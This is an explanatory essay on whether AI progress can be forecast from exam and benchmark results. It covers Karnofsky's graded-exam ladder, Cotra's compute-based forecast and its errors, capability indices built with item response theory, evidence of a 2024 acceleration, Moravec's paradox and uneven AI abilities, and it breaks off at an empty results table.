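# Forecasting AI progress from exam and benchmark results, and whether that progress is smooth

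## The idea of dating advanced AI from exam results

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. One of its simplest methods is the graded-exam forecast. A forecaster records which school, university and professional exams AI systems can pass and in which years, then extends the trend to an exam hard enough to represent the advanced AI in question. This method works only if AI progresses through human exams in some regular way, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

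Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the method in order to question it in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021). He asked readers to imagine that an AI system passes a 4th-grade science exam, meant for American children aged nine or ten. Later systems pass the 5th-grade exam, then the 6th-grade one. In time an AI earns a PhD, another writes a published paper, and eventually one does science worthy of a Nobel Prize. In this scenario, the steps come so regularly over so many years that an observer partway through could predict the date of "full-blown scientist AI" several decades ahead.

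Suppose AI passes the 4th-grade exam in year 0, the 5th-grade exam in year 2 and the 6th-grade exam in year 4, a pace of two years per grade. If a doctorate counts as nine years of study after 12th grade, it is fifteen steps above 6th grade. At the same pace, AI would reach the ability of a new PhD in year 34, thirty years after the forecast is made. The forecast is fragile because a small change in pace moves the date a lot. If each step after 6th grade took three years instead of two, the date would be year 49.

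Karnofsky wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He had in mind especially AI that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a conversation with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so.

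Even a rough date for transformative AI would change what a funder does. Cotra told Filan that if it had a fair chance of arriving within ten to twenty years, her organisation could make specific bets, because it would probably already know which institutions and kinds of AI model would matter. If the plausible range were forty to eighty years, it would make more sense to do slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, and to talk to the parents of future AI researchers.

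Karnofsky used the word "polite" for AI progress from one level of school to the next, and for a popular picture in which AI takes over the work of truck drivers first, then teachers, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. Either sequence would give society long notice and give forecasters a solid basis for predicting when advanced AI would arrive. He did not think anyone could count on progress being polite, partly because AI might acquire its abilities in a quite different order.

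The exam ladder is one version of a more general chart, which Karnofsky took from a report by Cotra. The chart plots "AI impressiveness", an overall judgement of how capable AI systems look, against time. A rising curve crosses a horizontal line that marks transformative AI. To read a date off the chart, a forecaster needs to know what the vertical axis measures, what shape the curve will take, and how high the line is. School grades are appealing largely because they seem to supply all three. Karnofsky thought experts would dispute any definition of the vertical axis.

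### Extrapolating causes

Karnofsky still saw some hope for forecasting. He noted that some things can be projected directly, as when a demographer extends the population count to estimate when the world will have ten billion people. No such count exists for how transformative AI has become, so he looked for an underlying cause that could be measured. He compared this to heating water. Water that has gone from 70°F to 150°F shows no sign of bubbling, but it will bubble at 212°F, so tracking its temperature gives much more warning than waiting for bubbles.

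The early weeks of COVID-19 followed the same pattern. In January 2020 there were few cases and few people sensed an emergency, but cases were growing exponentially, and some observers extended that growth and predicted full hospitals and closed schools. Climate scientists likewise base their projections on greenhouse-gas emissions, and they expect more warming by the end of the century than they would if they only extended the recent rise in temperature.

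For AI, Karnofsky suggested the size and cost of models as the equivalent of the thermometer reading. Both are related to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. A developer starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, and shows it examples. After each example, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make a right answer more likely next time. Karnofsky's example in *Forecasting transformative AI* is a network that sees a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat". Bigger networks and harder tasks need more calculation, and so more money. Training compute has been a good quantity to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

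Water has a known boiling point, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. Cotra estimated it from the human brain. Her report, which Karnofsky found the most informative forecast available, considered training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes days, weeks or months of thought. By its estimate, this would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. The report then projected when cheaper computing and larger budgets would make the training affordable, and arrived at about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. Its estimates of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. With the threshold this uncertain, exam results are of limited use for predicting when AI will reach it.

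By February 2026, the date looked about twenty years too late compared with the dates most forecasters then took seriously. Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 30% more productive every year, but the figure was later measured at about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute (the raw amount multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold in Cotra's model. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes less than six years instead of almost eleven.

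Extrapolating causes therefore did not guarantee Karnofsky a better date, but it gave critics inputs they could correct. Astral Codex Ten reports that when another analyst put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030. A graded-exam forecast is harder to correct this way because a school grade has no separate inputs. However, exams test what a system can do, and compute is only a means to that. Karnofsky himself listed AI capabilities, along with model size, among the underlying facts a forecaster might track, but said he knew of no reliable way to plot them.

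### What an exam result consists of

To test AI systems on an exam, researchers usually turn it into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, rather than entering the systems as candidates. They then use the benchmark to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that the test questions should not be in a system's training data. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the system was trained on the answers.

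The score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers. A pass mark turns a gradual rise in scores into a single event, the date when scores first reach the mark. That date depends on where people set the mark. If scores climb five points a year, raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 delays the first pass by four years, even though the AI is the same in both cases.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a system's result would be the percentage of them it outperforms. A label such as "4th grade" is a much looser baseline, because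 it indicates only which children an examiner expects to pass after a year of lessons. It doesn't show how an AI that took the test under other conditions compares with them.

Forecasts based on graded exams track frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, and often plot the best score so far. This line cannot fall, because a new model that scores below the record leaves it flat, so progress looks a little smoother than it does across successive releases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots results this way against levels of human experience. In cybersecurity, models managed apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 and began to complete expert-level tasks (typically ten years or more) in 2025.

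Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Saturation differs from reaching human level, because two models can both beat the human baseline while one is still clearly better than the other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the best model with the fifth best. It divides the gap between their scores by the gap's standard error, an estimate of how large a gap chance alone might produce. If *R* is the result, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error.

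Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to calculate the noise, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. For a benchmark of 400 questions, the square root is 20. If the best model scores 70% and the fifth-best 40%, the standard error is 15 points, *R* is 2, and the index is about 0.02. If they score 95% and 92%, the index is about 0.86, which falls in the "high" band. The index can also be high when the leading models all have similarly poor scores, so a forecaster has to look at the scores too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

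Saturation limits how long a forecaster can use any one exam to track progress. Scores level off near 100%, and a harder test has to replace it. Eventually there are no harder human exams to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. The higher steps on Karnofsky's ladder are a published paper and a Nobel-level discovery, and there is no exam for either.

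### Four meanings of smooth progress

Whether a graded-exam forecast can work is often put as the question of whether AI progress is smooth. That word runs together four claims:

1. **Order.** AI passes exams in the order in which people pass them, from lower grades to higher.
2. **Even spacing.** The time between one pass and the next stays about the same.
3. **Continuity.** Scores on each exam rise in small steps, without jumps.
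4. **Predictability.** A forecaster could set the dates in advance, from what was known at the time.

An invented example shows how easily they can differ. It uses five exams, for grades 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, each with a pass mark of 65 out of 100. The table gives the year an AI system first passes each exam in four imaginary histories.

| History | Grade 4 | Grade 6 | Grade 8 | Grade 10 | Grade 12 |
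|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Clumped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Shuffled | 8 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Accelerating | 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

In the clumped history, AI passes the exams in order of grade but at uneven intervals. A forecaster in year 2, having seen three passes a year apart, would expect the grade 10 pass in year 3, but it doesn't come until year 15. In the shuffled history, AI passes an exam every four years, but out of order. It passes grade 12 in year 12 and doesn't pass grade 8 until year 16, so anyone who took the grade 12 pass as proof that AI had mastered every lower grade would be wrong.

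The gaps in the accelerating history are eight, four, two and one years, so each is half the one before. A forecaster who noticed this in year 12 could date the last two passes correctly. Predicting the dates requires a rule that continues to hold, and equal gaps are only the simplest such rule.

Continuity concerns what happens between passes, so the table cannot show it. Suppose that in the steady history every exam is multiple choice with four options, and that AI scores 25, the score expected from guessing, until the year it passes, when it jumps to 85. Continuity then fails completely, but the passes still come in order and every four years. A forecaster who counts passes does very well, while one who watches only the grade 12 score sees no change for fifteen years and then a sudden jump.

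The opposite can happen too. If the grade 12 score rises from 25 to 45 over ten years, at two points a year, a forecaster would expect it to reach the pass mark of 65 in another ten. If the pace then rises to five points a year, the score reaches 65 in four years. The forecast is wrong by six years even though the score never jumped.

Predictability also depends on when someone makes the forecast. Anyone can check order, spacing and continuity once the record is complete. But in year 4 of the steady history, a forecaster has seen only one gap and has little reason to expect the next one to match it.

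Karnofsky's polite progress must be ordered, evenly spaced and predictable. It doesn't have to be continuous, since a forecaster could use sudden passes at regular intervals just as well. It must also be slow, which is not part of any meaning of "smooth". An AI that climbed one grade a month would progress regularly, but it would get from 6th grade to a doctorate in fifteen months.

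## The view that progress is steady enough to extrapolate

A forecaster would not need models to pass exams in a regular order if their general capability grew at a steady rate. Researchers who extrapolate AI progress think it roughly does. They accept that scores on a single exam may stay flat for years and then rise sharply, but they attribute this to the exam, which separates models only within a narrow range of ability. They expect something close to a straight line on a scale that covers both weak and strong models.

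### Why capability might grow steadily

Such a scale makes sense only if results on different tests move together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked this with data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. They gave each model a single number for its capability, which accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. So a model's results in mathematics are a fair guide to its results in programming, and a trend in one is evidence about the other.

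Models have so far specialised only mildly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's general index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the general index, so the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress. Companies are also close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's best model was nearer the frontier than at any time since February, and level with one of Anthropic's. A setback at one company would therefore barely affect the overall record.

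The inputs to AI have also grown steadily. Training compute has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and forecasters can get some idea of its future growth from plans for new data centres. Individual improvements to algorithms are harder to foresee, but there are many of them, so their effects may average out. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent improvements with the same average size, each with a standard deviation equal to that average. The standard deviation of the total is then only 10% of its average, compared with 100% if all the progress came from one improvement, because relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of improvements.

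Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, cited a long record of steady progress in optimisation software. On unchanged hardware, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. However, averaging across tasks does not smooth out progress if a single method improves performance on many of them at once.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

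School examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. They began by assuming that a score rises in proportion to capability, except that it sticks at 0% when the benchmark is far too hard and at 100% when it is far too easy. Smoothing the two corners of that bent line gives an S-shaped curve:

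score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is σ(0), or 50%. A large α means the score climbs quickly around that point, as it does when the questions are about equally hard.

Suppose that α is 1 and that capability rises by exactly one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty.

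| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C − D | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in the year (points) | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Capability improves at a constant rate, but the score barely rises at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off. In year 1, a forecaster who extended the latest gain of 7 points a year would expect the score to take more than five years to reach 50%, but it takes only two. In year 4, a forecaster using the same method would expect a perfect score in little more than a year, but the score is only 95% in year 6.

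Reversing the formula recovers capability from a score. If *p* is the score as a fraction, then α(C − D) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A rise from 2% to 4% moves the odds from 1:49 to 1:24 and adds 0.71 to this logarithm, as does a rise from 50% to 67%. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. A small early gain on a very hard test may therefore reflect substantial progress. But on a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more right answers, which a model could get by luck.

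The formula also lets researchers compare models that have no useful benchmark in common. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have α = 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. A weak model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 0, and a middling model that scores 88% has a capability of 2. If the middling model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 3. A strong model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 4. This puts the strong model four units above the weak one, even though neither benchmark is suitable for measuring both.

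Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore gave WinoGrande, a language benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They didn't use release dates or compute figures in the estimates, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

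Developers might inflate their scores on such a scale by training models for well-known tests. To check, Ho and colleagues made two estimates of capability, one using recent benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported and one using recent benchmarks they had not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, a difference chance could explain.

Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the scale of Ho and colleagues is about 24 ECI points. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects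 that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals.

How sudden progress looks depends heavily on the slope of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, about 145 points. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. If models gain 14 points a year, that rise takes less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

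### The forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues plotted models' capability against release date and found that the best models lay close to a straight line. Capability along that line rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months apart in 2025.

Steady growth in inputs would produce such a line. Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F by the equation C = k ln F + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Because of the logarithm, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to capability. They estimated k at 0.168, so a fivefold yearly increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units a year. They put the yearly improvement in algorithms at about 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the measured 0.55, but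 the match doesn't independently confirm the equation, because they calculated b as whatever compute left unexplained. Under this equation, the straight line depends on compute continuing to multiply at the same rate and algorithms continuing to improve.

Extending the line from late 2025 gave a capability score of around 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential, so the difference between slopes of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year becomes an elevenfold difference in time horizon after three years. The interval covers only uncertainty about the slope and assumes that the linear trend continues.

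Ho and colleagues tested the method by fitting a line to the models released by September 2024, extending it, and comparing it with what followed. The line was slightly too low over the next year. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date for the test, because that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Every model that later set a capability record in their data was a reasoning model.

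### Testing for a break in the trend

The missed forecast might have been bad luck or a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of growth. To find out, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines joined by a bend, with the bend at whatever date best fit the data. That date was April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On simulated data, the method usually caught a true doubling of pace within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace never changed, so a bend found this way is weak evidence by itself.

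Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the exercise on the ECI with data up to December 2025 and again found a bend in April 2024. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. These intervals are wide partly because only 17 record-setting models were available to fit the lines. Even so, the bent line scored better than the straight one in 90% of resampled datasets, on a standard measure that penalises extra complexity.

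For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI used a test closer to what a forecaster does. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI ran this contest on four measures of capability:

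- **The ECI** accelerated.
- **The time horizon** accelerated. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier sign of this, a possible fall in its doubling time from seven months to four in 2024.
- **An index built from several mathematics benchmarks** accelerated.
- **An index built from WeirdML** did not, and a single straight line predicted it best.

On the three measures that accelerated, the most accurate forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to earlier models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models. In a later update, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models.

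| Estimate | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Faster pace begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 | September 2024 |

The April date is odd if reasoning models were the cause, because nobody could use one until September. The method may be part of the reason, since two lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, and the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher scores in time. The estimates also cover different periods. The 6-point line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the 8.3-point line starts in December 2021 and includes the rise up to GPT-4.

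It is harder to say how general the acceleration was. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes over many attempts. WeirdML, which showed no clear break, also involves code, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions. The speed-up may have been partly confined to what developers trained for, or WeirdML's record may be too short to reveal a break, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

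The newer, steeper line, fitted in September, has since had its first test. It gives about 168 points for the week in November 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the model scored 174, at the top of that range, and warned that this was "just one data point". Scores on the index also change by a few points as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee put at 166, stood at 169 by November. A downward revision of the same size would put Fable 5.2 at 171, inside the interval.

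### How one wrong rate moved a date by decades

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" extrapolated from inputs rather than exam scores. The anchors were several guesses at the compute required, each based on a fact about biology. One of the largest, 10^45 calculations, was an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 calculations to train.

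Many critics called the anchors arbitrary, but Scott Alexander argues in his review that they did little harm to the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. If Cotra had kept only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, the forecast date would hardly have changed.

The forecast's main error was its growth rate for effective compute. Alexander describes the forecast as requiring effective compute to grow by about twelve powers of ten, which takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate of 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the compute required shifts the date by less than two years at either rate. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, the same growth takes about 13 years.

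Cotra acknowledged that she had less evidence for algorithmic progress than for the other inputs. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 matching AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, took about 44 times less compute than it had originally. The compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this figure to about 30% because she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and Alexander explains that later research found algorithmic progress can look ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

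Forecasters still know less about algorithmic progress than about any other input. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Alexander's review. They used only three families of models, and the plausible values ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth held up much better than her predicted date. Alexander counts only two kinks in the record, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had objected that some new way of building AI would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. No such method had appeared by early 2026, but he seems to have been right in arguing that the date should be earlier than the 2050s. Cotra's report is good evidence that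 inputs can grow smoothly for years, and that a forecaster who correctly assumes this can still miss the date by two decades.

### What a trend break does to a date

A break in the trend throws off a forecast of when a score will be reached more than a forecast of the score itself. On the trend for models before reasoning models, the ECI frontier was about 132 in September 2024 and was rising by a little over 6 points a year. Extending that line would have predicted a score of 150 in mid-2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, nearly two years earlier. Using the rate of 8.3 points a year from Epoch AI's longer record, the forecast would have been late 2026, still more than a year too late.

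When the pace of progress changes, the error in a forecast depends on how much time was left until the predicted date. On the exam ladder, AI passes 6th grade in year 4 and is due to match a new PhD in year 34. If the pace doubles in year 6, the remaining 28 years shrink to 14, and AI reaches the PhD level in year 20. A level predicted for year 10 would arrive in year 8, only two years early. Extrapolation is therefore safest over short periods, and the dates people most want from it, those for transformative AI, may be the most exposed to this error.

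Forecasters also learn of a break late, and even then they don't know what shape the new trend will take. Several accelerating curves predicted the measures in Epoch AI's contest almost as well as the two straight lines did. Over a year or two, an accelerating curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Suppose the index gains 14 points in the coming year. If it keeps gaining 14 points a year, it will be up 42 points after three years and 140 after ten. If each year's gain is 20% larger than the last, those totals will be about 51 and 363.

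Ho and colleagues mention that capability could fall below the trend line if growth in compute slows, or rise above it if AI systems speed up AI research. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures cover all new capacity, and companies can still devote a larger share of it to their biggest training runs, so frontier models will not necessarily improve more slowly.

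Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's report for giving the improvement of algorithms and the fall in the price of compute a single value each. He thought each should have been a range of values that could change over time. Cotra let readers vary her assumptions, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

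## The view that AI does not follow the human order of difficulty

Even if AI's general capability grew steadily, a forecaster could not tell from that which exam it would pass next. Exams are ranked by how hard they are for people. A 12th-grade paper counts as harder than a 4th-grade one because older pupils pass it and younger ones don't. This ranking works for children because they start with similar brains, eyes and hands, and then have similar lessons. AI has a different starting point, so a paper's grade level may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

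Karnofsky pointed out that computers played chess better than any human by 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Telling them apart was still the subject of a public contest in 2013. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which people find hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s. In Erdil's view, the difficulty of a task for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI.

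Karnofsky added that even a child's progress would be hard to extrapolate if nobody knew how children usually develop. Without that knowledge, someone who watched a child from birth to age eight would have little reason to guess that the child was a third of the way to starting a business or making an original scientific discovery. People can guess this about a child only because they have seen others grow up, and they have no earlier case to go by for AI.

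### Ladders of brain size and task length

Karnofsky sketched two other orders that AI might follow. In one, AI matches larger and larger brains, first managing the hardest things an insect can do, then a mouse, then a monkey, then a human.

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already put dates on a similar sequence. He expected robots with the brain power of a reptile in about 2000–2010, robots that learn like small mammals in the 2010s, robots as smart as monkeys in the 2020s, and robots that reason like humans in the 2030s. He estimated reptile brain power at a billion calculations per second and human brain power at ten trillion, 10,000 times as much. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes about 27 years.

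School exams would give almost no warning of progress on this ladder. A nine-year-old's brain is already close to adult size, so the 4th-grade exam and the doctorate are at nearly the same level. A forecaster who waited for AI to pass its first exam would see no progress for decades, and then see it pass exams at every level at almost the same time. A forecaster who compared robots with animals would have plenty of warning.

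AI has not followed this order. It already passes licensing exams in law and medicine, in the decade when Moravec expected robots to be as smart as monkeys. He did expect reasoning programs to be far more capable than robots in some areas. But he thought they needed small amounts of clean information prepared by people, and that a robot's own model of its surroundings would eventually supply this information instead. He did not anticipate how capable a system could become by learning from ordinary text.

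In Karnofsky's other order, AI would first do anything a human can do in one second, then anything a human can do in ten seconds, and so on. Most exam questions take a few minutes or less, whatever the grade, so AI would pass many grades at nearly the same time and then seem to stall. Suppose a typical question takes one minute, a doctorate takes 8,000 hours of work, and AI needs two years for each tenfold increase in task length. The doctorate is 480,000 times as long as the question, or nearly six tenfold increases, so AI would complete it more than eleven years after passing the exams. A forecaster who counted grades would be badly misled, but one who tracked task length, as researchers now do with time horizons, could anticipate the doctorate.

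Either order could be regular, but it is hard for a forecaster to know in advance which one AI will follow, if any.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec became interested in animals because of a disappointment in early AI research. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could interact with the world directly. The reasoning programs had performed about as well and as fast as first-year college students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec judged this much worse than what a six-month-old child can do.

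The gap was still there in 1991. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess well enough to rank among the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. Any machine that roboticists could build to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution: for hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They think reasoning is the harder skill because they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers came along.

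He also judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement, which put its best and worst abilities a trillionfold apart relative to a person's. If computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years, they reach human level at arithmetic in roughly 1951 and at perception and movement in roughly 2031. Erdil's date for multiplication is close to 1951. His date for drawing boxes around cats, which is only one part of perception, is a decade or more before 2031.

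*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will turn out easy or hard. This is a fair complaint about the popular version, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. Adding two small numbers is easy for both, but people remember and quote the reversals instead. Those reversals show that the human order is unreliable, which is enough for the argument against the exam ladder, but a few of them can't establish that AI follows the opposite order.

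### Why abilities grow unevenly

Evolution may explain why people find seeing easy, but not why a modern AI model can write a proof and then miscount the mugs in a picture. That is probably due in part to the material that models learn from. Language models learn mainly from text, and people tend to write down what they had to work out, such as proofs, programs and legal arguments. Hardly anyone explains in writing how to see that a cup is behind a jug, because every reader can already see it. Good records of physical action are even scarcer. For example, a film of someone cracking an egg doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed.

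Reinforcement learning probably widens the gap, because it needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds at almost no cost. A developer needs an expert to judge a lesson plan, and needs a robot and a kitchen to score attempts at tidying a kitchen. Models therefore get far more practice at tasks whose answers a computer can check, whether schools teach those tasks early or late.

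Exams don't reveal the resulting weaknesses, because examiners choose questions that distinguish between candidates, and a question that everyone gets right can't do that. If a fraction *p* of the candidates answer a question correctly, the variance of the marks on it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when they all do. So no 4th-grade science exam includes a question about which of two cups is nearer. Moravec noticed that in everyday life, too, people don't appreciate how remarkable perception is, because every human and most animals have it.

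Teachers can safely assume that a nine-year-old who passes the exam also has many skills it didn't test, because nearly all nine-year-olds have them, but they can't assume the same of an AI system that passes.

### An exam made of easy questions

Researchers use the word jaggedness to describe AI that does well at tasks people find hard but badly at tasks people find easy. The contrast had become extreme by November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary questions that AI models sometimes get wrong. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

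Kelly and colleagues at Google began with embarrassing AI failures that people had posted on social media. They then wrote new questions, each meant to test a single basic skill, such as counting objects or putting a list in order. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would be absurd for a leading model to fail. Four people answered each question with pen and paper, and the researchers discarded it if fewer than three answered correctly. They wrote three variants of each surviving question, changing such things as names or layout, which made 136 families of four questions.

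They asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated two main scores. The first is accuracy on a single try. The second is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen right answers. This second score is very strict. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right on five of six tries, it scores 33% for the whole family, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those six tries avoid the mistake.

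| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, maths and algorithms | All 16 tries, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
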